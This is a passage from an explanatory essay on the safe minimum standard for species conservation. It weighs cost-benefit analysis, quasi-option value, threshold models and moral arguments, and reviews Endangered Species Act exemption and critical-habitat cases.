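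Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed an alternative in 1989, in which the planner keeps the whole range of probabilities and judges each option by the probability least favourable to it. Under this rule, letting the plant go extinct in the insurance game has an expected loss of $12 million, so the planner preserves it. Bishop and Scott count such "maximin-like" rules as further support for the standard.

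But the lottery game is a problem for this rule too, because caution about probabilities can favor letting a species go extinct. Suppose the disease is certain and the biologists disagree about whether the plant holds the cure, again with estimates of 4 and 12 percent. At 4 percent, preserving the plant has an expected loss of $106 million: $10 million for preservation and a 96 percent chance of losing $100 million to the disease. Letting the plant go extinct loses $100 million, so the cautious planner does not preserve it.

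### Quasi-option value

Mainstream environmental economists have a separate argument for preservation, based on what people may learn by waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that efficient policy will generally restrict an activity somewhat when its environmental costs are uncertain and irreversible. The argument works even for a planner who cares only about expected value.

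Suppose a government can develop a valley now, for a gain of $12 million, or wait. If it waits and then develops, it gains only $8 million. By then it will know whether keeping the valley wild is worth $20 million or nothing, which are equally likely. If the government has to commit itself today, preservation has an expected value of $10 million, so it develops the valley and gains $12 million. If it waits, it preserves the valley when that proves to be worth $20 million and otherwise develops it for $8 million. The expected value of waiting is

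½ × $20 million + ½ × $8 million = $14 million.

Waiting is better by $2 million. An analyst who overlooked the chance to learn would have valued the undeveloped valley at $10 million instead of $14 million, and the $4 million difference is its quasi-option value. Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that this differs from the value of the information to the whole decision. In this example, the information is worth only $2 million, because without it the government would have developed the valley and gained $12 million.

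According to the OECD, the argument requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If the government would learn nothing by waiting, it should develop the valley at once. It should also do so if delay would reduce the gain from development to less than $4 million, or if the chance that preservation is worth $20 million is below one in three. So the government needs the probabilities that Bishop thinks are missing.

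Even when the conditions hold, quasi-option value justifies postponing development, but not a standing rule against it. In the example, the government waits, and in half of the cases it learns that the wild valley is worth nothing and develops it. Under the safe minimum standard, it would keep the species there alive whatever it learned about the valley's value, unless the cost was intolerable.

The value of waiting can also count against conservation, since the OECD notes that investment costs may be irreversible too. If saving a fish requires a hatchery that would be useless for anything else, a government might do better to learn more before paying for it. However, the fish could go extinct while the government waits, which would also be irreversible. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) relates quasi-option value to Avinash Dixit and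 Robert Pindyck's work on investment. A firm that can put off an irreversible investment has a similar reason to keep its options open.

Bishop doubted in 1977 that quasi-option value could help much with decisions about species. Their usefulness may emerge over centuries, and he thought that nobody knew the possible outcomes, their values or their probabilities even approximately beyond the next decade or two. He thought the concept was useful over shorter periods, where it helps show that the net cost of preservation may be smaller than it looks.

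### When cost-benefit analysis supports the standard

Margolis and Nævdal derive a safe minimum standard from the ordinary aim of maximising expected welfare. In their model, a harmful quantity such as pollution builds up over time. It poses no risk of catastrophe until it passes a threshold, after which the yearly chance of catastrophe rises with the distance past the threshold. Crossing the threshold does no damage in itself, and society can remove the risk by bringing the quantity back down. The safe minimum standard is to let the quantity build up no further than the threshold.

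Stopping there is the best policy if the catastrophe would do yearly damage of at least

*A*\* = *K* + *r*(*r* + *δ*)*m*/*λ*.

Here *K* is the yearly cost of keeping pollution at the threshold, *m* is the cost of avoiding the last tonne of emissions, *r* is the discount rate, and *δ* is the share of the pollutant that disappears naturally each year. The last symbol, *λ*, is the amount by which the yearly chance of catastrophe rises for each tonne just past the threshold. (The formula restates their condition in simpler notation.)

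Suppose farms release phosphorus into a lake. Keeping the lake at the threshold costs $1 million a year, and avoiding the last tonne costs $200,000. The discount rate is 5 percent, and the lake loses 15 percent of its phosphorus each year. If each tonne past the threshold adds one percentage point to the yearly chance that the lake's ecosystem collapses, *A*\* is $1.2 million.

If a collapse would do $1.2 million of damage a year, the gain from releasing one tonne too many equals the expected loss. The tonne saves the farmers $200,000. Because it washes out slowly, it adds about five percentage points to the chance of collapse over the years, after discounting. A collapse would also end the $1 million a year spent on protection, so the net loss would be $200,000 a year. At a 5 percent discount rate, that is worth $4 million today, and the expected loss is five percent of that, or $200,000.

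The planner needs to know only a lower limit for the damage and for the risk that each tonne adds. If the damage is certainly at least $2 million a year, and each tonne certainly adds at least one percentage point to the risk, the condition holds and the planner can adopt the standard. Margolis and Nævdal regard this as Knightian uncertainty, because the planner has only a lower limit for the probability. Their condition also gives Bishop's cost clause a definite meaning. Once *A*\* exceeds the lower limit for the damage, the planner can no longer use this method to show that the standard is worth its cost.

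Much depends on how sharply the risk begins. If each tonne adds only a hundredth of a percentage point, the damage has to reach $21 million a year for stopping at the threshold to be best. If the risk starts so gently that its slope at the threshold is zero, the best policy accepts at least a little risk, however large the damage and however steeply the risk rises later. Smooth increases in harm, like those Hillebrand's team usually found, are therefore a problem for this defence too, although the team's data measured ecological effects and not the chance of a catastrophe.

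Laws sometimes create sharp thresholds that don't exist in nature. Margolis and Nævdal give the example of the American Clean Air Act, under which local authorities risk losing control over development policy if pollution exceeds a federal limit. A local government may do best to keep pollution from exceeding that limit even if the health risk rises smoothly on both sides of it.

Margolis and Nævdal say that their result still holds when the threshold's location is uncertain, if the analyst recalculates the risk and starts from the lowest level at which the threshold might lie. But the recalculated risk can rise too gradually at that level for the result to apply. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 60 tonnes. Just above 50 tonnes, the chance that the lake has passed it is small, and the added risk if it has is also small. The product of the two has zero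 slope at 50, so by Margolis and Nævdal's own condition it is not best to stop there. The economist Diekert notes that models give different results on this point. An unknown threshold may lead to a safe minimum standard or to less precaution, depending on what control costs and how much risk it removes.

### Nescience and rules of thumb

All of these methods start from a list of what might happen. Bishop and Scott's idea of nescience, that the planner cannot complete this list, is therefore a problem for the theories they cite in support as well as for cost-benefit analysis. They mention penicillin from a mould, digitalis from foxgloves and the cancer drug Taxol from the Pacific yew, each of which must have been wholly unexpected not long before its discovery.

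An analyst who has listed the possible outcomes must still value them and assign them probabilities. To value a possible cancer cure from a plant, for example, the analyst would need to know when researchers will develop it, how common that form of cancer will be by then, which other treatments will exist, and how rich people will be. Assigning probabilities is also difficult, because the probabilities of all the listed events must add up to one minus the probability of a surprise, and nobody knows how to estimate the probability of an event that nobody has thought of.

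Maximin does not solve the problem, because planners may not have identified the worst outcome. Bishop and Scott also doubt that planners should let the worst consequence anyone can imagine dominate their decisions. They turn instead to Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality. Simon argued that people cannot fully solve most real problems, so they work with simplified models, and that rules of thumb can be rational for someone with limited information and time. He was describing how people behave, whereas Bishop and Scott want a theory of how people ought to choose. They tentatively suggest the safe minimum standard as one rule of thumb for decisions that threaten a species, and say that a full theory will need more research.

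The suggestion is reasonable, but either choice can bring surprises, and a dam might have unexpected benefits just as a fish might. The case for protecting the fish depends on the fact that people can usually build the dam later but cannot bring back the fish. This is a good reason for caution when people can wait for the dam, but a weaker one when those who need the water would have to leave the valley in the meantime.

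A rational planner may therefore follow the safe minimum standard, but rejecting it is not necessarily a mistake in reasoning. Margolis and Nævdal come closest to showing that rationality requires it, but their argument depends on a sharp enough rise in risk and some firm minimum estimates. Seidl and Tisdell add that people can reasonably disagree about what is possible and about how much risk to bear. Two people who disagree in this way about the fish cannot settle it by calculation and have to argue about what society owes to those who would bear the loss.

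## Is the safe minimum standard a sound middle path between strict precaution and cost-benefit analysis?

Bishop's version of the safe minimum standard can be criticized from both sides. Supporters of cost-benefit analysis ask why anyone should stop using it when a species is at stake, and supporters of strict precaution ask why any sum of money should justify an irreversible loss. Defenders of the standard have to answer each objection without conceding the other.

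### The charge of inconsistency

Critics of the safe minimum standard argue that the reasons that justify business as usual cannot also justify a switch to the standard. Suppose a government uses cost-benefit analysis to choose between two bridges, but not to decide whether to build a dam that would wipe out a fish species. If the analysis counts everything that matters, ignoring it makes people worse off. If it misses something important, the government should not have relied on it for the bridges either. Farmer and Randall (1998) answer this objection in *The Rationality of a Safe Minimum Standard*.

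Farmer and Randall reply that the social welfare function, which ranks possible states of society by how well off people are in them, may be incomplete. A society may be able to rank the two bridges but not cheap electricity now against a chance of a medicine in a hundred years. The government can then consistently follow the ranking where one exists and use a different rule elsewhere.

Being unable to rank two options is different from judging them equal. If the dam and the fish were exactly equal in value, an extra $10,000 in benefits from the dam would make it the better choice. Someone who finds the choice hard would probably still find it just as hard with the extra money, which suggests that the two options were never on a common scale. Cost-benefit analysis puts them on one anyway, because it always produces a net sum.

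However, incompleteness gives no reason to favour the fish. If society has no ranking of the two options, choosing the dam is no more of a mistake than choosing the fish. Farmer and Randall need a separate reason for making safety the default, and theirs is that many moral positions support it.

Another answer draws on a point in Randall (2020), *On Intergenerational Commitment, Weak Sustainability, and Safety*. Expected values are a good guide for someone who makes many bets and can withstand a run of losses. A government that builds hundreds of bridges can rely on cost-benefit analysis because it can expect savings on some to offset overruns on others. Randall points out that this reasoning fails when there are few trials or when one bad result is ruinous.

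This seems the better answer to the critics, because it explains both why the ordinary method works and where it stops working. But many decision theorists defend expected utility with axioms of consistent choice, which do not depend on repetition. The argument also applies better to a fishery that feeds a whole population than to an obscure fish species, which a rich country can lose and carry on much as before.

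### Moral agreement on a safety default

Bishop and Scott report that Randall and Farmer, in a 1995 paper, examined three major schools of ethics and argued that all three support considering a safe minimum standard to protect future generations. Such agreement would be useful because governments have to act before philosophers settle their disputes, but how useful depends on how much the schools agree on. One way to test this is to examine the three families of moral theory that philosophers most often distinguish, which judge actions by their consequences, by duties, or by what people could agree to.

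Someone who cares only about consequences will protect the fish if protection is cheap and the loss might be large. But because this person wants the best overall result, they would drop the default and use trustworthy probabilities if biologists one day supplied them.

Someone who believes in duties may say that nobody should gamble with things other people may need when those people cannot consent to the risk. But it is hard to say who holds the corresponding right. Michael Toman discusses this problem in a 1994 article that appears in the US Environmental Protection Agency's volume of workshop papers, *Integrating the Environment and the Economy* (1995). Future people's circumstances depend on what the present generation chooses, and so may their existence. The dam will change who moves to the valley and who has children with whom, so someone born there a century later may exist only because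 it was built. Some writers avoid the problem by directing the duty towards humanity as a whole and the ecosystems that support it. Toman warns that giving the group unlimited priority over the individual has led to dangerous forms of social order.

On the third view, people who did not know which generation they belonged to might agree to insure one another against disaster. Real generations can't make such a bargain, and Randall (1994), in the conference draft *Making Sense of Sustainability*, concedes that no contract would bind a present society to the standard for the benefit of distant ones. He calls the standard a commitment that a society might make for ethical reasons. The agreement might not favour the fish either. Economists often apply John Rawls's theory of justice to generations by asking what would be best for the worst-off one. If growth continues, the worst-off generation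 is the present one, which may need the dam.

All three views can therefore support protection when it costs little and the possible loss is large. They begin to disagree as the cost rises, because each has a different reason for stopping. The moral theories support protection as a default, but they do not determine when its cost becomes intolerable.

### When to switch rules

A society that uses both methods also has to decide which one to apply in each case. Toman imagined a square on which people place every possible environmental impact, such as the loss of half the world's tropical forest, according to how much damage it would do and how hard it would be to reverse. If the damage is modest and reversible, markets and cost-benefit analysis are enough. If it is large but reversible, the present generation may mainly need to compensate later ones. Later generations can probably absorb small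 losses, even irreversible ones. The safe minimum standard matters most when the damage is large and irreversible, where Toman would place a heavier burden of proof on anyone who wants to go ahead.

Toman keeps damage and irreversibility on separate scales because putting a price on irreversibility would assume that some payment can make up for any loss, which many ecologists deny. The scheme gives the government a reason to treat the dam differently from the bridges, since the government can replace a badly placed bridge. But Toman draws a fuzzy boundary and expects people to disagree about where it lies. Ecologists may want to include irreversible losses even when the damage looks small, while economists who are confident that substitutes will be found may look mainly at the size of the damage. *The Difficulty in Defining Sustainability*, an article in the magazine *Resources*, similarly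 describes the standard as a "socially determined demarcation" between moral imperatives and ordinary trade-offs.

Norton and Toman (1997), in *Sustainability*, suggested a "two-tiered" system as a starting point for bringing economists and ecologists together. Later accounts by Bishop and Scott and by Seidl and Tisdell both put everyday choices on one tier and the safe minimum standard on the other. They number the tiers differently but, more importantly, they disagree about whether economic costs can override the standard. Bishop and Scott say that society may still decide against it, whereas Seidl and Tisdell say that everyday concerns may not overrule it. Toman (1994) is closer to Bishop and Scott, because he rejects a rigid hierarchy and would let society change the rule if preserving nature costs too much.

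Perrings and Pearce, who argued that only an ethical judgment can set the margin of safety near a threshold, give a different reason to switch. According to Seidl and Tisdell, Perrings and Pearce want society to set the total limit and the market to allocate use within it. On the trout lake, the government might allow forty boats and auction the licences, so that the most profitable boats do the fishing.

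Conventional economic aims can justify such a margin, and Perrings and Pearce go too far when they say otherwise. Suppose each boat earns $90,000 a year after the ordinary damage it does, a collapse would cost $5 million, and the boat that triggers it is equally likely to be any from the forty-first to the sixtieth. The forty-first boat then carries a 5 percent chance of collapse, or an expected loss of $250,000, so an economist who maximises expected value stops at forty. The case for an ethical limit therefore depends on the lack of usable probabilities as well as on the threshold.

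### The trustee's duty

Antony Scott's 1999 work, which he and Bishop summarise, starts from the common view that the present generation holds the earth's resources in trust for later ones. Under American law, a trustee is expected to be more careful with other people's property than a business owner would be with his own. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held in 1950 that a trustee's primary duty is to preserve the assets and keep the principal safe. Bishop and Scott infer that people who take this duty seriously should give high priority to conserving resources, even if that means slower growth.

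The analogy explains how a government can take a risk with one project and refuse a similar risk with another, even if it assigns the same probabilities to both. It may take a risk when the people who would bear the loss chose that risk, but it should be more careful when they have no say.

The trustee argument is weakest on what counts as the principal. A trustee who sells a field at a good price and buys sound bonds may have served the beneficiaries well. A government that builds the dam and invests the $10 million for later generations could claim to have done the same. That claim relies on weak sustainability, which requires each generation to pass on at least as much total wealth, counting machines, knowledge and nature together. The trustee argument protects the fish only if nothing else can take its place, and trust law cannot establish that. Unlike an ordinary trustee, the present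 generation must also live off the assets it manages.

### The value of one more species

Supporters of cost-benefit analysis can also question whether large losses are plausible. Simpson and Craft, who put the value of one more species to drug research at about $33,000, estimated that losing a quarter of all species would cost drug research $111 billion in present value. That is about 0.01 percent of projected gross world product. They explained the small numbers by the paradox of diamonds and water. Water is essential to life, but an extra litre is cheap because there is so much of it. Likewise, if millions of species might yield drugs, losing one leaves plenty of others to search.

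These figures would make protecting many species look like a very poor investment. Bishop's $3 million a year for the condor's habitat, paid indefinitely, has a present value of $100 million at a discount rate of 3 percent. That is about three thousand times Simpson and Craft's estimate, ignoring inflation between the two studies. Protecting the condor would need to bring other benefits worth almost $100 million to pass a cost-benefit test.

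Bishop and Scott object that the estimates cover only drugs, and they also dispute how easily one drug can replace another. Simpson and Craft had remarked that a new drug usually displaces an existing one, and that even aspirin helps with some symptoms of AIDS. Bishop and Scott reply that people kept looking for an AIDS treatment even though they had aspirin. Only one of the two models that Craft and Simpson later compared assumes close substitutes, and Bishop and Scott say that economists lack the data to choose between the models.

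Biotechnology adds to the uncertainty. It could make individual species less valuable if researchers learn to get what they need from a few, or much more valuable if it creates new uses for them. Bishop and Scott compare the present generation to the Europeans who first saw the New World and thought its resources were inexhaustible.

They also object to measuring the loss as a share of world output. AIDS reduces output only modestly, yet governments treat it as a very serious problem because it does great harm to the people who have it. The choice of total makes the loss look even smaller. If $111 billion is 0.01 percent of the total, the total must be around $1,100 trillion, which is many years of world output. A disaster that ruined several countries could look minor as a share of that total.

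The replies show that large losses are possible but not that they are likely, and Bishop and Scott admit that the fears may be overdone. Their case is also stronger against losing a quarter of all species than against losing one. A species with no known special role, among millions of others, probably has a low expected value to drug research. But a government that allows species to go extinct one at a time for this reason could lose a quarter of them without ever deciding to do so. Protecting species by default guards against that cumulative loss, but it also means spending too much on many species that no one would have missed.

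### Permission for extinction

A supporter of strict precaution can object that the cost clause allows the loss the standard is meant to prevent. Bishop and Scott accept that Bishop's version permits extinction, and they suspect that most writers on the standard could imagine cases where society ought to choose extinction. Officials might also invoke the clause in every case. Suppose that twenty valleys each have a proposed dam and a river with its own species of fish. If officials accept in every valley that $8 million is too much to give up, they will approve all twenty dams, and the standard will save none of the species even though officials followed it each time.

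One remedy is to make the exception hard to get. Seidl and Tisdell distinguish the burden of proof, which determines who must prove a claim, from the standard of proof, which determines how convincing the proof must be. Officials can require the developer to provide strong evidence that the cost of protection is intolerable, without requiring the developer to prove that the dam will never do harm, which is impossible.

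Removing the clause would create a different problem, which Randall illustrated in 1994 with a model of a renewable resource. Suppose a community needs 20 tonnes of wood per generation to avoid extreme deprivation. In the worst case, 50 tonnes of standing forest regrow to only 50 by the next generation, so 50 is enough to preserve the forest if nobody cuts any. If the community leaves 80 tonnes standing, they regrow to 100, and the next generation can take its 20 and leave 80 again. Randall argues that the safe minimum standard should be the higher figure, because it sustains both the forest and the people.

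Now suppose a generation inherits 90 tonnes. If it takes the 20 it needs, it leaves only 70. In the worst case, the forest regrows to 85, the next generation leaves 65, and the forest keeps shrinking until it can no longer replace itself. To leave 80, the first generation would have to live on 10 tonnes. Randall finds little basis in ethical theory for requiring a society to sacrifice itself for later ones, and he doubts any society would do it.

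He concludes that governments should act early, while protection requires only modest sacrifices. Farmer and Randall add that societies with less tolerance for sacrifice have to act sooner. The cost clause, which can be an excuse for giving up, is then also a reason to protect early. If people know that they will not accept a cost above $8 million, they should protect the fish before the cost gets that high. Acting early helps with threats that people notice in time, but it doesn't help a generation that has already inherited too little. Randall suggests that richer societies could help such a community return to a sustainable path.

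### Intolerable for whom?

The dam example shows why Hampicke asked for whom the costs are unacceptable. If 400 families in the valley bear the $8 million cost of giving up the dam, each family loses $20,000. If 10 million taxpayers share it, each loses 80 cents. The loss might well be intolerable for the families but hardly could be for the taxpayers, though the cost to society is the same.

According to Seidl and Tisdell, Hampicke concluded that future generations require a fairer distribution of wealth within the present generation, rather than the sacrifices they seem to ask of it. He also thought society should be wary of departing from the safe minimum standard, because all later generations would have to live with the result.

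Randall reached a similar view in 2020. Many of the richest natural areas are in the tropics, where poor people live off them, and he argues that anyone who asks these people to use less should compensate them. He mentions a proposal for a conservation fund financed by a 1 percent tax on world trade. But money replaces lost income more easily than lost autonomy, and moving whole communities is harder still. Existing schemes that pay people to protect nature have had limited success, partly because they cover small areas and often pay too little.

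Compensation will not remove every conflict, but Hampicke's question improves the cost clause. Officials should ask whether the cost would still be intolerable after the people who can afford it had paid their share. Otherwise a government could refuse to compensate the 400 families and then cite their hardship as its reason for letting the fish die out.

### A narrower rule for daunting threats

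Randall's 2020 paper keeps a safety rule but reserves it for "daunting threats". He uses a model by Barfuss and colleagues in which a community can exploit a resource lightly without risk, or heavily at the risk of collapse. Suppose a village needs 10 tonnes of fish a year. Light fishing always yields 12 tonnes. Heavy fishing yields 30, but each year the stock has a 10 percent chance of collapsing and yielding nothing. A collapsed stock has a 30 percent chance of recovering each year.

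Under heavy fishing, the stock is healthy three-quarters of the time, so the long-run catch averages 22.5 tonnes a year. Fishing safely yields just over half as much and keeps the village just above subsistence, a condition Randall calls a poverty trap. But if the village fishes heavily, it needs savings to survive a collapse, and even five years' supply of food would run out in about one collapse in six.

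Randall argues that larger and more diverse societies have less need of safety rules, because a village within them can trade, borrow or move if a local resource collapses. He accepts that this has limits, including the capacity of the planet as a whole. He would require every generation to maintain total wealth, and add safety rules for a few critical resources, for natural features that people especially treasure, and for risks out of proportion to the possible benefits.

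This restriction makes the switch from cost-benefit analysis easier to justify, because ordinary ways of managing risk fail in the cases that remain. But it also gives up much of what Bishop wanted. As far as anybody knows, the fish in the dam example is neither critical nor famous, so Randall's rule might not protect it. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop wanted to protect such species because nobody could tell which would turn out to matter.

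### Is the middle position stable?

The safe minimum standard becomes cost-benefit analysis if officials call a cost intolerable whenever it exceeds the probable benefits, and they then need the estimates that the standard was supposed to make unnecessary. The standard becomes strict precaution if they never call a cost intolerable. Under Bishop's test, officials avoid both outcomes by judging how much the present generation can fairly give up.

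That test still has to take some account of benefits. Otherwise society would have to pay as much to save an obscure moss as to save the insects that pollinate its crops. But if the acceptable cost depends on what would be lost, somebody has to judge how much the loss matters, which is part of cost-benefit analysis.

Applying a safety rule does not require a full cost-benefit analysis. Randall lists three things to assess first: the evidence for the threat, the size of the worst harm, and how well the best remedy is likely to work. Officials can use these to sort threats into rough classes without pricing each loss or giving it an exact probability. For example, they can know that pollinators matter more than a species of moss without putting a value on either.

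A safe minimum standard is probably more stable if society decides in advance how much it will pay to avert each class of threat. When officials judge each case afresh, they can see the benefits of a dam but don't know those of the fish species it threatens, so they will usually face pressure to build. If the government has already committed to paying up to $20 million to save any fish species, it can reject the dam if forgoing it costs less than that, without estimating the value of any medicine the fish might yield. Neither economics nor moral theory determines the $20 million limit, so someone with the authority must choose it.

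## Who decides that a cost is intolerable, and how has that worked in practice?

In the United States, federal officials decide whether saving a species costs too much, and Congress sometimes overrules them. Under the Endangered Species Act of 1973, officials must ignore cost when they decide whether to list a species as endangered. When they designate critical habitat, the areas a listed species needs to recover, they may leave places out on economic grounds unless the species would then go extinct. Since 1978, a committee of senior officials has been able to exempt a project from the Act even if the project would wipe out a species.

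*Implementing the Safe Minimum Standard Approach* (Berrens, Brookshire and colleagues, 1998) argues that this legal framework is consistent with the safe minimum standard. But the Act gives no figure for an excessive cost, so we can learn what officials have treated as excessive only from the cases.

### Tellico Dam

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, was building Tellico Dam when a biologist found the snail darter, a fish about three inches long, in the river the dam would flood. As first written, the Endangered Species Act made no exception for projects that would jeopardise a listed species. By 1978 the dam was more than 80 percent complete and Congress had fully funded it, according to *God Squad Grants Endangered Species Exemption* (2026), a law firm's note on the legal news site Mondaq. The Supreme Court stopped the dam anyway, reading the Act as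 requiring the government to halt extinctions "whatever the cost".

The ruling amounted to Ciriacy-Wantrup's original standard, without a cost clause. The cost of saving the fish was what the finished dam would have been worth, minus the cost of finishing it. The money already spent on the dam made the ruling look wasteful, but it was not part of that cost because no decision about the fish could recover it.

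Less than five months after the ruling, Congress created the Endangered Species Committee, nicknamed the God Squad, and gave it the power to grant exemptions. This added a cost clause to the law in the same year that Bishop published his version of the safe minimum standard, which also had one.

The committee considered Tellico in January 1979 and unanimously refused an exemption. Charles Schultze, a member as chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, observed that the dam's benefits would not cover even the cost of finishing it. On that reckoning, protecting the snail darter cost nothing, so no version of the cost clause could have justified losing it. Later that year, Congress used a rider to a spending bill to order the agency to finish the dam regardless of the Act. President Carter signed the bill, and the dam went into operation.

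The snail darter survived. Biologists had moved some of the fish to another river and later found more elsewhere, and the government took the species off the endangered list in 2022. But Congress could not have known in 1979 that the fish would survive, so its survival does not show that the decision was a reasonable risk.

### The committee's tests

The committee consists of six federal officials and at least one representative of the affected states. According to Mondaq's *Interior Secretary Convenes Endangered Species Committee (Aka "God Squad")* (2026), to grant an exemption it must ordinarily find that the project has no reasonable and prudent alternative, is of regional or national significance, and is in the public interest. The project's benefits must also clearly outweigh those of any alternative that would conserve the species, and neither the agency nor the applicant may have made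 commitments of resources that the Act forbids. An exemption needs five votes, and the committee must attach measures to limit the harm.

Suppose a smaller dam upstream would spare the fish in the running example but be worth $7 million instead of $10 million. The committee would compare the two dams, so saving the fish would cost $3 million. It might find that $10 million clearly outweighs $7 million without considering a $3 million sacrifice intolerable. In this respect the law is closer to Krutilla and Fisher's approach, which gives preservation the benefit of the doubt, than to Bishop's. If the committee also counted the fish's value among the smaller dam's benefits, it would have to estimate that value, which Bishop wanted to avoid.

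Under the Act, the burden of proof shifts once a species is listed. Before listing, somebody has to produce evidence that the species is in danger, so a plant that nobody has studied gets no protection. After listing, any federal agency that builds, funds or licenses a project has to ensure that the project is unlikely to jeopardise the species. An applicant for an exemption then has to make the case for going ahead. The law therefore favours caution about known risks to listed species, but it does little to protect the undiscovered species that worried Bishop.

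Most conflicts never reach the committee. When government biologists conclude that a project would jeopardise a species, they must look for changes that would avoid the danger. Mondaq's *Invoking The "God Squad" In A National Energy Emergency* (2026) explains that the agency typically adopts those changes and the project goes ahead. The threat of a ban gives the biologists bargaining power even if nobody expects a ban. The rarity of exemptions therefore does not show that protection is nearly always cheap, because developers and biologists may often have reduced the cost by redesigning the project, or developers may have paid it without applying for an exemption.

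### The committee's decisions

Law firms disagree about how often the committee met before 2026. *Invoking The "God Squad"* counts three meetings, while Mondaq's *Endangered Species Act ‘God Squad’ Exempts Offshore Oil And Gas Operations* (2026) counts four. The committee had decided only three applications by then, two of them, Tellico and Grayrocks, on the same day.

| Project | Species | Committee's decision | What followed |
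|---|---|---|---|
| Tellico Dam, Tennessee (1979) | Snail darter | Refused | Congress exempted the dam |
| Grayrocks Dam, Wyoming (1979) | Whooping crane | Granted with conditions | The developers built the dam and paid to maintain crane habitat |
| Federal timber sales, Oregon (1992) | Northern spotted owl | Granted for 13 of 44 sales | The government withdrew its request in 1993 |
| Gulf of Mexico oil and gas (2026) | Rice's whale and others | Granted for the whole programme | Environmental groups sued |

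The timber case comes closest to an ordinary use of the cost clause, because the committee examined the sales separately and rejected most of them. But environmental groups alleged that the White House had privately pressed members to vote for the exemption. A federal appeals court held that such contacts were illegal and ordered an inquiry. The new Clinton administration withdrew the exemption request before the dispute was settled.

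In the Gulf case, the committee did not have to weigh costs, because a separate clause requires it to grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds one necessary for national security. Nobody had used this clause until Pete Hegseth, whose title is now Secretary of War, invoked it in March 2026. He argued that lawsuits under the Act threatened a reliable supply of oil and gas. On March 31, the committee voted unanimously to exempt the federal oil and gas programme in the Gulf.

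The oil industry was already operating in the Gulf under conditions set by government biologists. Mondaq's *Interior Department Convenes Rare Endangered Species 'God Squad' Committee Meeting* (2026) mentions vessel restrictions meant to prevent collisions with Rice's whale, a species with perhaps 50 animals left. Protecting the whale would therefore have meant giving up the Gulf's oil only if one of the lawsuits had stopped production. In an ordinary application, the committee would have had to consider how likely that was and whether a narrower exemption would be enough, but Hegseth's finding removed that requirement.

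In June, a federal judge dismissed a challenge to the fisheries agency's 2025 analysis because the exemption had made it moot (Farah, 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*). As of December 2026, no court seems to have overturned the exemption, and the committee does not seem to have met again.

Four cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but political pressure explains them better than high costs do. Congress overrode the Act for Tellico, a dam whose benefits did not cover its costs, and the broadest exemption required no finding about cost. A defender of the cost clause could point out that the committee got Tellico right when it applied the tests, but the override suggests that a sound test is not enough if elected politicians can ignore the result.

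### Fishes of the Colorado River

Economists have a larger role under the rules for critical habitat. Officials compare the benefits of including an area with the benefits of leaving it out, and may not leave it out if the species would go extinct as a result. The ban on jeopardising the species still applies in any area they leave out. These rules come closer than the exemption committee to a safe minimum standard that cost cannot override, because cost can affect how much critical habitat a species gets but cannot justify its extinction.

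Berrens and colleagues' first case concerned four endangered fishes of the Colorado River basin: the razorback sucker, the Colorado squawfish, the humpback chub and the bonytail chub. Dams had cut up the fishes' range and evened out the spring floods they need to breed. *The Endangered Species Act and Critical Habitat Designation* (Watts, Noonan and colleagues, 1997) describes how the economic study estimated the cost of protecting them.

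Biologists worked out what flows and habitat the fish needed. Economists then estimated how providing these would affect farms, power stations and recreation. They showed rafting and fishing outfitters charts of the old and new river flows and asked which weeks of business they would lose. Engineering consultants calculated that changing dam releases would require 121 megawatts of new generating capacity. The economists put these direct effects into input-output models, which trace how a fall in one industry's production reduces its purchases from others. They compared projections for 1995 to 2020 with and without protection for the fish.

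The gains and losses nearly cancelled out. New Mexico would lose about $12.3 million of output a year, partly because the Navajo Tribe might be unable to expand an irrigation project. California would gain $16.8 million because it would receive water that upstream farms did not use. The basin as a whole would gain $6.5 million a year in an economy of about $1.3 trillion, which is too small to distinguish from zero in the models.

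The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants* (1994), the rule that designated the habitat, also explains how large a loss would have led the Service to consider excluding an area. The growth rate of the American economy averaged 2.85 percent from 1959 to 1991, with a standard deviation of 2.26 percentage points. The Service reasoned that an economy could absorb a loss within its normal fluctuations. If a state's output or employment fell below its projected level by more than those fluctuations, the Service would consider excluding habitat there and then check whether the exclusion would cause an extinction.

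The Service excluded nothing. New Mexico had the largest loss of any state as a share of output, at 0.0279 percent, and that loss would have had to be about 80 times larger to reach one standard deviation. The rule's wording, "1 percent SD from the projected baseline", is unclear, but the loss was also far below 1 percent.

This threshold defines an intolerable cost numerically without assigning the fish a monetary value. Like Bishop's test, it depends only on what people would have to give up. But it is high enough to strongly favor protecting the fish. For New Mexico, one standard deviation was about $1 billion a year. People may also cope with a bad year because they expect the economy to recover, whereas protecting the fish would reduce output every year. Normal variation in growth is therefore a poor guide to how large a permanent loss people can bear.

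The accounting may also have made the cost look smaller. Most of the fishes had been on the endangered list for years before their critical habitat was designated, so the economists attributed only 10 percent of the combined cost of listing and designation to the designation. If New Mexico's $12.3 million is only that tenth, the full loss was about 0.28 percent of the state's output. That is still an eighth of one standard deviation, so counting the full loss would not have changed the decision under that threshold.

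The protection seems to have prevented extinction without bringing a full recovery. In July 2026, the Service moved the razorback sucker from "endangered" to the less serious "threatened". The Center for Biological Diversity, an advocacy group, objected in *Trump Administration Curbs Razorback Sucker Protection Despite Reproduction Failures, Colorado River Crisis* (2026) that introduced fish still eat the sucker's young and that the river's flow is declining.

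### Local and national costs

The second case covered the woundfin and the Virgin River chub, in a fast-growing region of Utah, Nevada and Arizona. The fish needed water that farms were already giving up to towns. Protecting the fish would speed up this shift, and towns would have to build reservoirs earlier or use less water.

Protecting the fish would cost the region output worth $59.8 million in present value between 1995 and 2040 if the towns built early, but $20.9 million if they relied mainly on saving water. Much of the difference came from Washington County, Utah, where residents of the St. George area each used 465 gallons of water a day. The conservation plan would have reduced this to about 260 gallons, roughly what people used in Phoenix.

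Washington County's loss was $47.5 million with early construction. Watts and colleagues give this as 0.0016 percent of the county's output, but their percentages for the Virgin River appear to be fractions that were not multiplied by 100. For example, they report a loss of $59.8 million as 0.0001 percent of the region's output. The region produced about $28 billion a year, which had a present value of almost $700 billion over the study period, so the loss was about 0.009 percent. If the county's figure is also a fraction, its loss was 0.16 percent of output, still well below the threshold for the Colorado fishes.

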